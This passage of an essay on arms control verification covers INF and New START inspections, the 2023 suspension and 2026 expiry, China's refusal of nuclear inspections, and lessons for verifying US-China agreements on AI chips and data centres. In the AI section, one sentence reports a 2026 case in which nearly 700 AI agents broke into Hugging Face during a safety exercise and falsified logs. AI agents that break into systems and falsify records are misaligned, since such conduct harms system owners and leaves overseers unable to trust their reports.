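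Moscow said it had given East Germany the missiles before the treaty took effect. By that account, Moscow no longer owned them and did not have to destroy them, and East Germany did not have to declare them because it was not a party to the treaty. American officials were dissatisfied with this explanation and said that a transfer after the two sides had reached agreement would have been a violation. The exact date mattered because nearly six months passed between the treaty's signing and its entry into force. Whether or not the transfer was legal, the Soviet list covered only Soviet missiles and so left out missiles equal to a tenth of the declared stock of that type.

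Inspectors also contributed little to the later dispute over Russia's ground-launched cruise missile, because their inspections had ended in 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* lists US findings of a violation for each year from 2014 to 2018, which the United States had to base on other intelligence.

### Why a cheat had to worry about both

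Sceptics can argue from this record that satellites did most of the verification, while inspectors went where the host allowed them and confirmed what an honest government had declared. No team ever found a hidden missile force. According to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, Gerard Smith, who negotiated SALT I, once testified that if he had to choose, he would prefer national technical means to on-site inspection because inspections could raise ambiguities. In 1987, six Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee thought Moscow had cheated so often that any treaty it was willing to sign would be impossible to verify.

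As sceptics argue, satellites mattered more for counting deployed forces, and inspectors were unlikely to come across an undeclared base. But the sceptics judge each method as if it had to detect cheating alone. Satellites cover a whole country in little detail, while inspectors see a few declared places in great detail. Together they would have made cheating difficult, as the SS-20 shows.

Suppose the Defense Intelligence Agency's lower figure had been right, and the Soviet Union had wanted to keep about 350 undeclared SS-20s. Without inspections, it could have left them in their sheds, where American satellites had never been able to count them. Once it agreed to let inspectors into those sheds, it would have had to move the missiles out by road or rail before July 1988, from bases that satellites were already photographing. It would also have needed somewhere else to hide them, and could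 never have returned them to a declared base without risking a short-notice inspection. The inspectors would probably not have found the hidden missiles, but they would have forced the Soviet Union into activity that satellites could detect.

Inspection works much better against a large hidden force than a small one. The 24 SS-23s were already outside the Soviet army and missing from the declared list, so nobody had to move them to avoid inspectors. Hiding several hundred missiles would have been far harder, and in 1992 the director of central intelligence felt able to rule out cheating on that scale.

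## 2020–2026: inspections stop, the data exchange ends and New START expires

In the spring of 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections because of COVID-19. The pause made sense because inspectors and their escorts spent days together in aircraft and closed buildings. Both governments meant it to be temporary, but inspections never resumed. In the treaty's last six years each side was entitled to 108 inspections and made two, both before the pause.

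The data exchange and notifications continued for almost three years, but neither side could now inspect a missile to check its declared number of warheads.

The treaty nearly ended during the pause in inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first Trump administration offered in late 2020 to extend it briefly if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. Two weeks after taking office in 2021, President Joe Biden agreed with Putin on a five-year extension, the only one the treaty allowed, but inspections did not resume with it.

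### From a pause to a refusal

By the summer of 2022 Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the pandemic was no longer the main obstacle to inspections. In early August Russia temporarily withdrew its sites from American inspection. According to the Russian news report *Рубио обвинил Россию в многолетнем нарушении СНВ-III*, published by RBC, Russia said that sanctions by the United States and its allies were hindering its inspectors. The complaint was mainly about travel and visas. Russia still took part in the data exchange that September.

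According to NTI's *The End of New START*, Washington tried to restart both inspections and commission meetings in the second half of 2022, but Moscow refused. Moscow's cancellation of the Cairo session that November suggests that visas were not the real obstacle.

The United States first accused Russia of violating New START on 31 January 2023, because Russia would not admit inspectors. Russia's Foreign Ministry had already accused the United States, in May 2021, of being 101 launchers and bombers over the limit. That figure was close to the 97 converted launch tubes and bombers that the two sides had disputed since 2018.

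### Suspension and countermeasures, February to June 2023

Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023. He said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the West was seeking its "strategic defeat" in Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he would resume implementation only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. He later said that Russia would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

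The formal notice reached Washington on 28 February, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications the same day. In response, the United States withheld its own data update from 1 March and its notifications from 1 June, steps that the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes as lawful countermeasures. The United States also refused to admit Russian inspectors. It still published its overall totals that spring, Defense Daily reported, so Moscow could see those but no longer received the details for each base.

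| Layer | When it stopped | How it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Spring 2020 | Both sides paused them; Russia refused to resume them in 2022 |
| Commission sessions | November 2022 | Russia called off the Cairo session and refused later ones |
| Russian notifications | 28 February 2023 | Suspension |
| Six-monthly data | March 2023 | Russia sent no update, and the United States withheld its own |
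| Flight-test data | 2023 | Russia would not discuss which launches to cover |
| American notifications | 1 June 2023 | Countermeasure |
| Notices of missile launches | Continued | They came under a separate agreement of 1988 |
| National technical means | Continued | They did not depend on the treaty |

Under the 1988 agreement, each country tells the other before it launches a long-range ballistic missile. The Russian Foreign Ministry said it would continue exchanging these notices, according to *რუბიო*, a Georgian-language report by Radio Tavisupleba. Both governments had an interest in this because an unannounced test could look like the start of an attack, but the notices do not help either country count the other's weapons.

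### Did the treaty allow a suspension?

Either side could withdraw from New START on three months' notice, but the treaty had no provision on suspension. The general law of treaties does allow a country to suspend all or part of a two-party treaty if the other country has committed a "material breach", roughly a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose.

Russia claimed that the United States had breached the treaty. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), issued on the day the treaty expired, cited problems with the treaty's implementation as one reason for the suspension. According to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, the ministry argued that American actions had made full implementation impossible. It also complained that American missile defences upset the balance between offensive and defensive weapons that the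 treaty had recognised.

The converted launch tubes and bombers were probably Russia's best evidence. If Russia was right that they still counted toward the treaty's limits, the United States had been in serious breach since 2018. But Russia kept exchanging data for five years after the dispute began, so the dispute had evidently not made the treaty unworkable. Putin's conditions for returning to the treaty also had nothing to do with launch tubes. The missile-defence argument was even weaker, because New START did not limit the number of interceptors.

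The United States told Russia in a diplomatic note on 14 March 2023 that the suspension was "legally invalid" and that Russia remained bound by all its obligations. It proposed an emergency session of the commission that month, and Russia promptly refused. By June both governments were withholding much the same information, which Russia called a suspension and the United States called a countermeasure. A countermeasure is meant to push the other side back into compliance and to end when it complies, so the United States considered the treaty still in force and held that Russia could return to it at any time.

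### Judging 1,550 warheads without data

The State Department had to report to the Senate every year on whether Russia was complying with New START. These reports are the best public evidence of what the United States lost when the inspections and data exchange stopped.

The United States lost fairly little of its ability to verify the limits on missiles and bombers. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, judged that satellites and other remote means could probably still confirm the limits of 700 and 800. In its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 540 deployed missiles and bombers, 160 below the limit of 700, so an American analyst could have missed dozens and still correctly concluded that Russia was complying.

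The same declaration listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so routine changes could have put Russia over it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reproduces an estimate that Russia has 12 missile submarines with 192 missiles. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that those submarines carry about 704 warheads, or nearly 60 each. If one submarine had returned from a long overhaul and reloaded its missiles, Russia would have been nearly 4 per cent over the limit until it removed warheads elsewhere. While the treaty was working, Russia would have had to report that those missiles were deployed again, and the next data update would have shown whether it had removed enough other warheads to stay within the limit.

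In its report on 2024, the State Department said it could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout the year. It said Russia was probably close to the limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times. The department had "high confidence" that there had been no large-scale activity above the limits. The next report, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, went further, saying Russia had "likely exceeded" the warhead limit toward the end of 2025. It repeated the statement about large-scale activity almost word for word. Neither report found that Russian non-compliance threatened American national security.

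The Federation of American Scientists notes that the suspicion about 2024 came from national technical means alone, so remote intelligence provided some evidence about warheads. Analysts could perhaps see which submarines were at sea and which silos were in use, then multiply the number of missiles of each type by the number of warheads that type usually carried. That method would not reveal whether crews had removed a few warheads from other missiles to compensate.

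Independent estimates are no more precise. Kristensen and his colleagues write that Russia appears to remain below the treaty's limits, but their own figures put about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines, a total of 1,596, which exceeds the warhead limit even without bombers. They say their totals differ from the treaty's partly because they count bomber weapons differently, but this cannot explain an excess on missiles alone. The estimate may include submarines that were in the shipyard. It was not meant to show whether Russia was a few dozen warheads over the limit, and it will become less accurate without official data.

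The State Department admitted that inspections and data exchanges would not have removed all doubt. They would, however, have given analysts a Russian figure to check. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it intended to respect New START's limits but would not discuss American concerns or provide information to ease them.

Verification was still effective by Nitze's standard, because the United States was confident it would detect any violation large enough to matter. The harm was mostly political. The United States could not prove or rule out a small violation, and those who distrusted Russia could point to three years of unresolved suspicion. After the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023 "after years" of violations.

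### The offer to keep the limits

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to New START's central limits for a year after it expired. He did not offer to bring back inspections or the data exchange. He made the offer conditional on the United States not taking steps that would upset the existing balance of deterrence.

The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) summarises the American debate that followed. Supporters said that an extra year would give Washington time to decide how to respond to China's growing arsenal without also worrying about new Russian deployments, and that it could still prepare to add warheads in the meantime. Opponents feared that one renewal would lead to another and delay an increase that might take several years. They also asked how anyone could tell whether an offer without verification was sincere.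 Some experts suggested restarting inspections and data exchanges before the treaty expired, so that an informal arrangement would at least start from verified figures, but neither government took this up.

President Donald Trump first said that Putin's proposal sounded "like a good idea", but he never formally replied. In an interview published on 8 January 2026, he said, "If it expires, it expires. We'll just do a better agreement" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). New START expired on 5 February. That day Trump posted that the two countries should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one.

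For a few days it was unclear whether an informal deal existed. American and Russian officials had just met in Abu Dhabi for talks on Ukraine, and the news site Axios reported on 5 February that they had discussed observing the limits for at least six months. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed that they had talked about arms control but said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, said he was not aware of any informal understanding, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*. Yeaw also said that the United States had rejected Putin's offer and called New START a "bad deal". RFE/RL reported that he objected, among other things, that the treaty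 covered only two of six groups of weapons, counting strategic and shorter-range arms in the United States, Russia and China separately.

Russia has said it will keep its side of the proposal. Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). But Moscow no longer receives American data, so it would have to rely on satellites, intelligence and American publications to judge whether the United States was still within the limits.

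A pledge to respect the treaty's numerical limits also leaves out its rules for counting weapons. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), a podcast episode with Stein, Jeffrey Lewis said he thought Russia's Oreshnik missile should have counted under the treaty. In his view, Putin treats it as an intercontinental or intermediate-range missile depending on which suits him. Lewis said that without agreed definitions, each government can decide for itself what counts as a deployed strategic weapon.

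### Talks and forces since February 2026

The two governments stayed in contact. On the day New START expired, they agreed to restore the high-level military dialogue suspended in 2021. On 23 February their representatives met in Geneva to discuss a possible multilateral treaty, according to Fakti.bg (2026), citing Reuters. American officials met Chinese officials the next day, because the United States wanted China in any new agreement.

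Little seems to have come of this by the summer. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the treaty's end on the United States, which he said wanted to use its spare capacity for warheads, according to the state-run Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). Six months after the treaty expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined a dialogue under current conditions. On 20 October, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026), Peskov called the lack of any treaty "extremely dangerous" and said that talks were urgent. The day before, Trump had said that he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping.

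In November the American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). A few days later the three presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's Sputnik report, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026). There was still no public sign of new limits, data exchanges or inspections.

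Both countries can deploy many more warheads without building new missiles. The table combines estimates by the Federation of American Scientists with those of Kristensen and colleagues, who work there.

| Weapons | Warheads the US could add | Warheads Russia could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | Up to 400 | About 400 | Several years |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 in practice | 200–300 | Months |
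| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Hours to weeks |

New START's counting rule for bombers would already have allowed the fastest of these increases, so the treaty's expiry matters more for missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty, warned senators in February 2026 that Russia could pull ahead if both sides began adding warheads. Her warning concerned how quickly each side could add them, and the United States could probably still add more in total.

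The United States has also begun preparing to reopen the submarine launch tubes it disabled under New START. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for this, with work to start after 1 March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expects the work to take months or years and to face strong internal opposition. The decision gives some support to Russia's old complaint that the Navy could reverse these conversions. Lewis remarked that the Russians won't know if American submarines now go to sea with more warheads.

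American analysts have lost similar opportunities in Russia. On 12 May 2026 Russia announced a successful flight of the Sarmat, a heavy ICBM meant to replace the SS-18. It was the missile's first known successful flight since April 2022. Under New START, Russia would have had to exhibit the Sarmat to American inspectors, as it did with Avangard in 2019.

The treaty's end also removed several of the executive branch's duties to report to the Senate. According to NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*, these included an annual certification that American satellites and other remote means could adequately monitor Russian compliance. The executive branch can still release information voluntarily. In March 2026, for example, the American command responsible for nuclear forces published an estimate of about 4,600 Russian warheads, the first official American figure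 in more than three decades.

The loss of experienced people is harder to measure, because there seems to be no public count of how many trained inspectors either country still has. By the time New START expired, there had been no inspections under it for almost six years, far longer than the gap after START I. Many of its inspectors will have retired or moved to other jobs. The Federation of American Scientists says that funding cuts at the State Department, the Energy Department's nuclear non-proliferation office and the office of the director of national intelligence have reduced America's capacity to carry out a new agreement.

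The Federation considers it implausible that either country will admit the other's inspectors soon. One of its researchers has co-written a proposal for "Cooperative Technical Means", under which governments would use their own or commercial satellites to check the number of missile launchers and track bombers. Such an agreement could probably verify limits like New START's 700 and 800, but like SALT, it would not count the warheads on each missile.

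## China's refusal of data exchange and inspection

American officials wanted any successor to New START to include China. John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser until 2019, said that two-country treaties "don't make sense when you're in a multipolar nuclear world", according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*. He complained that China could build as many weapons as it liked because it was outside any such treaty. Rubio has since said that real arms control in this century is impossible without China, Sputnik reported.

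China has declined to exchange data on its nuclear forces or to accept inspections of them. It has never published how many nuclear weapons it has, it has no agreement with the United States on announcing missile launches, and no foreign inspector has counted its missiles.

### "Come down to the Chinese level"

In 2020, the first Trump administration invited China to join its talks with Russia. Hua Chunying, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied in June that China's nuclear power was "not on the same order of magnitude" as that of the United States and Russia, according to China Daily (2020). The American and Russian delegations met in Vienna later that month without China. In July, Fu Cong, head of the ministry's arms control department, told journalists that if the United States would come down to the Chinese level, China would "be happy to participate the next day" (Associated Press,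 2020). At the time, the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet* put the American and Russian arsenals at about 6,000 warheads each, including retired ones, and China's at roughly 300.

Fu did not expect his offer to lead anywhere, and said in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020) that such cuts might not come in his lifetime. He also called the invitation a ploy to give Washington an excuse to leave New START. Biden's extension of the treaty a few months later, without China, counts against that claim. But in 2026 the United States let New START expire while insisting on an agreement that included China, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific* (2026) noted. This was very similar to what Fu had predicted, but it doesn't mean the American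 demand was insincere, because China's arsenal had roughly doubled in the meantime.

The Chinese government restated its position in its first white paper on arms control in 20 years, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). The paper says that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" and must keep making deep cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. It says all nuclear-weapon states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe", but gives no number at which that would happen.

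The white paper says each country should decide for itself what to reveal. It argues that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present, and that China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is the most practical form of openness. But a foreign government can't check a promise about intentions the way inspectors can check a serial number, and critics have called Chinese proposals for a general no-first-use pledge unenforceable.

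### Why a small force needs secrecy

China's promise not to strike first also helps explain the secrecy. Under such a promise, a country's missiles are useful only if enough of them survive an enemy's attack to strike back.

If an attacker knows where all of a country's 20 missiles are and has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, two missiles survive on average, and there is a 12 per cent chance that none do (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). With 200 missiles and the same odds, about 20 survive, and the chance of losing all of them is practically zero.

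If the attacker fears that the smaller country has another ten missiles it hasn't found, it has to expect 12 survivors instead of two, which may be enough to deter it. The smaller country gives up that protection if it declares 20 missiles and lets inspectors confirm the number. The larger country loses much less from the same exchange, because its attacker already had to expect 20 missiles in return.

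Fu said fairly openly that China's force was so limited that it needed a "certain degree of ambiguity in terms of its numbers" to deter an attack. He added that American missile defences made the problem worse. In the example of a force of 20 missiles, an attacker that could shoot down two or three might hope to stop all those that survived its attack.

An agreement could protect some of these secrets. START I did not require Russia to report where its truck-mounted missiles were from day to day, and the SALT II data base gave totals without locations. But for a force of 20 missiles, the total is also worth hiding, so the SALT II approach would not have met Fu's objection, though it might suit a larger force better.

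Secrecy also has a disadvantage for China. Fu's interviewer, Elena Chernenko, pointed out that it allowed American officials to claim that the arsenal was growing fast. Fu said the Pentagon's latest estimate was in the low 200s, while Chernenko said that Marshall Billingslea, the American arms control envoy, had spoken of 1,000 warheads. Fu would not confirm either number. American estimates of the SS-20 force had varied similarly before Moscow declared the force.

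### A force that is no longer so small

Fu said in 2020 that China did not need to enlarge its forces "too much". In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists estimated that it had about 600 warheads. The Pentagon's report on Chinese forces that December gave a total in the low 600s for 2024 and a forecast of more than 1,000 by 2030. The argument from size has weakened but still applies, because China has about 12 per cent as many warheads as the United States, up from about 5 per cent in 2020. The American total is a little over 5,000, including retired warheads.

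The argument from survival has weakened more. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in northern China. In 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded more than 100 of them. An attacker who couldn't tell which silos were loaded might have to target them all, which would take about 600 warheads at two per silo. China would lose this advantage if it showed inspectors which silos were empty, but not if it declared how many it has, since satellite images already show the number.

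Some analysts think the larger arsenal could make China more open. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) describes an argument to this effect by Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University. Wu argues that China used to avoid most measures to reduce nuclear risks because they might expose its weapons, and that it may now be confident enough in their survival to take part. The white paper offers little direct support for this, since it repeats China's old position on secrecy even though the number of warheads has about doubled. A government in the middle of a build-up also has reason to hide its progress, and outsiders can't tell that motive from a wish to protect a small deterrent.

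The Soviet record partly fits Wu's argument. Moscow kept its figures secret while it was behind, and first declared them in 1979, when it had more launchers and bombers than the United States. But it accepted inspectors only after Gorbachev changed Soviet policy, years after it had reached parity. Moscow had also offered a few inspections under a test ban in the early 1960s, when it was much weaker, but these would have checked suspected nuclear tests, not missile counts. One country's history is weak evidence, but if it is any guide, a stronger China might publish totals some years before it let anyone verify them.

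China says it does not want parity, which makes the comparison harder to apply. If China stops well short of the American total, only American and Russian cuts can close the gap.

By holding out for a treaty with China, the United States goes without agreed limits on Russia, whose stockpile is more than seven times as large as China's by American estimates. Supporters of the American demand can answer that a limit negotiated with Russia alone might leave the United States with too few weapons to deter both countries, and that this risk grows as China adds warheads.

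### What China has accepted

China does admit foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the white paper, it had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, and no other member had received more. The white paper also supports a verifiable ban on producing nuclear material for weapons and a legally binding protocol to verify the ban on biological weapons.

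China accepts inspections under the chemical treaty but objects to nuclear ones. That treaty bans the weapons for every member, and its inspectors work for an international organisation that visits American plants under the same rules. A country that has given up chemical weapons loses no military protection when its factories are inspected. Nuclear inspections under a treaty like New START would send American officers to the weapons that China relies on to deter the United States.

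China has also agreed to announce some missile launches. It signed a notification agreement with Russia in 2009, and it told several governments before it fired an ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024. It gave notice again before it fired a missile from a submarine into the same ocean on 6 July 2026. A Defence Ministry spokesman said this notice showed the "openness and transparency" of China's forces, according to Xinhua's *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026).

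A US State Department official said China's notice of the missile launch came only a few hours ahead, lacked detail and fell "considerably short" of what the other four recognised nuclear powers provide, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US criticizes China over limited notice before missile launch*. New Zealand said Pacific countries had two hours' warning, whereas the 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow requires at least 24 hours.

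Even two hours' notice is useful, because it tells radar operators that the missile they are about to see is probably a test. But because the notice is voluntary, China chooses whom to tell, when, and how much. The State Department asked China to commit to a regular arrangement covering all intercontinental missiles and space launches. In August the United States and other countries raised the matter at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and urged use of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary launch-notification scheme that China has not joined. The Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed their statement as political, according to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026).

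### Talks that depend on Taiwan

American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. The Americans pressed for more openness about China's forces and for steps to reduce the risk of war, but the talks reportedly made little progress, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. China suspended the talks in 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

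Russia had already tied inspections to the war in Ukraine, but by then it and the United States had decades of experience with them, while the American and Chinese delegations had met once.

Officials quietly resumed contacts in 2026, meeting on the sidelines of international meetings to discuss American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing. The White House said in late September that Trump had argued for three-way arms control talks during Xi's visit to the United States. On 15 October the Chinese embassy in Washington told reporters that consultations were possible if the United States created the right conditions, above all by respecting China's key interests. According to China Radio International (2026), the Foreign Ministry said the next day that the United States should first meet its special responsibility to disarm.

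### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first joint talks between leaders of the three countries. Their declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The fourth has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a line Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

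The declaration sets no limits and no date for the dialogue to begin, and it doesn't mention data or monitoring. Putin told reporters that it did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three governments would stay in touch at working level. There has been no public sign yet of a first session.

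Two statements from that day suggest that China's terms may be softening. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). This would be a much smaller demand than Fu's, since it would leave about 1,700 of the roughly 3,700 warheads in the American military stockpile, nearly three times China's total. But only Trump has described the offer, and he said that a reduction would be hard for him. Xi's published statement left out China's usual condition that the two largest powers make deep cuts first, but the omission may mean little, since his Foreign Ministry had repeated the condition a month earlier.

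*Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Xi also proposed "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" for the three countries. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with a three-way agreement to announce missile launches, since China and Russia already have such an agreement, as do Russia and the United States. China could then open a communications centre like those that have carried American and Russian treaty messages since 1988. Neither step would require China to reveal how many weapons it has.

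The Council's most ambitious suggestion is a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country, the same limit as New START. Lewis has noted that China would probably stay below it even with a missile in every launcher, so the limit would barely constrain China. The Council warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification. Satellites could count the launchers, as they did under SALT I, but the United States would still have to guess how many of the new silos held missiles.

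## What the record offers for a bilateral agreement on AI

No two governments have an agreement on AI that lets one side's inspectors check compliance on the other's territory. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed at those talks that each country warn the other about AI incidents. The proposal did not cover American export controls on chips.

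Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. The White House then announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for reporting incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. China's Foreign Ministry welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

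Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Nine days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks mentions such an agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep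 humans in charge of military AI*). In the Chinese account, Xi said only that AI should always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had scheduled the next formal dialogue for 27 November. No public account of its outcome seems to be available yet.

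In September, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would admit outside evaluators to work inside their laboratories, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Like the resident inspectors at Votkinsk, these evaluators would be there every day. But the promises are voluntary and give China no right to see an American laboratory.

Even the incident channel will first need domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would have to make its big AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Russia and the United States could announce missile launches without such rules because an army knows when it is about to launch a missile, whereas an AI company may not know what its systems have done. VOA cites a case from 2026 in which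 nearly 700 agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, so Washington could not have warned anyone until OpenAI noticed.

### What researchers have proposed

Several researchers have gone much further than the two governments in working out how a real limit on AI might be verified. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker studied three kinds of nuclear agreement and asked what they implied for AI systems trained on thousands of specialised chips. He concluded that, with preparation, the problems would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control had managed. That preparation would mean developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a partial verification system early, with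 legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

CargoScan, the US X-ray system at Votkinsk, shows why preparation matters. The United States had the right to X-ray missiles there from 1988 but had no working machine until 1990.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and four colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The missile treaties also relied on overlapping checks, though they had no whistleblower programmes. Many of the devices the paper describes do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

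Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart are less concerned about the missing technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they argue that access can often replace it, because inspectors who can walk through a data centre need fewer sophisticated devices. The United States and the Soviet Union did the reverse in the 1972 SALT agreements, relying on satellites because they could not agree on access.

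In November 2025 Scher and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The draft would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of every computing cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. It follows the missile treaties in requiring declared sites, inspections and a promise not to interfere with national technical means. The researchers admit that governments do not now have the will to sign it.

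A 2026 analysis from Uppsala covered 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, extending well beyond nuclear weapons. That breadth is useful because the American and Russian record covers only two countries and one family of weapons.

The thresholds in the draft treaty are easier to judge when expressed as time. The table is based on an H100 performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, a plausible rate in a large training run.

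| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 20,000 | 35 hours | 145 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A cluster of 16 chips is too slow to be much of a worry, which explains the low threshold. But that threshold would cover a great many universities and ordinary companies, whereas the INF Treaty covered 161 sites in all.

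### A list of data centres and chips

Data exchange is probably the easiest treaty instrument to copy. The biggest AI data centres draw as much power as a town and need substations and rows of cooling equipment, so satellite images can show where they are and how they grow. Each government could declare the location, power supply and number of chips of its large sites, and the other could compare the list with its own satellite images.

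The attribution rule would also carry over. An agreement could count every chip of a given type as a fixed number of standard chips. Without such a rule, two honest governments could declare the same number of chips and have very different amounts of computing power, because chips differ greatly in speed and China is trying to replace American chips with its own.

Satellites can count silos but not chips, so an analyst would have to estimate the number of chips at a site from its power supply. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, so a 140-megawatt site could hold about 100,000 of them. If the analyst's estimate of the power supply were 15 per cent too low, they would miss about 15,000 chips. The chip count could also be too high if the site had spare power or used some of it for non-AI work.

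Ownership is another difficulty. The Soviet Defence Ministry knew what missiles it had because it owned them all. Private companies own most American chips, often rent them to other companies, and may treat the number as a commercial secret. Chinese companies do some of their computing in other countries. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres on 16 November, but it would be hard to confirm that nobody was still renting them through a middleman. An agreement that listed only chips on each country's own soil would have the same kind of gap as the INF memorandum, which left out East Germany's SS-23s.

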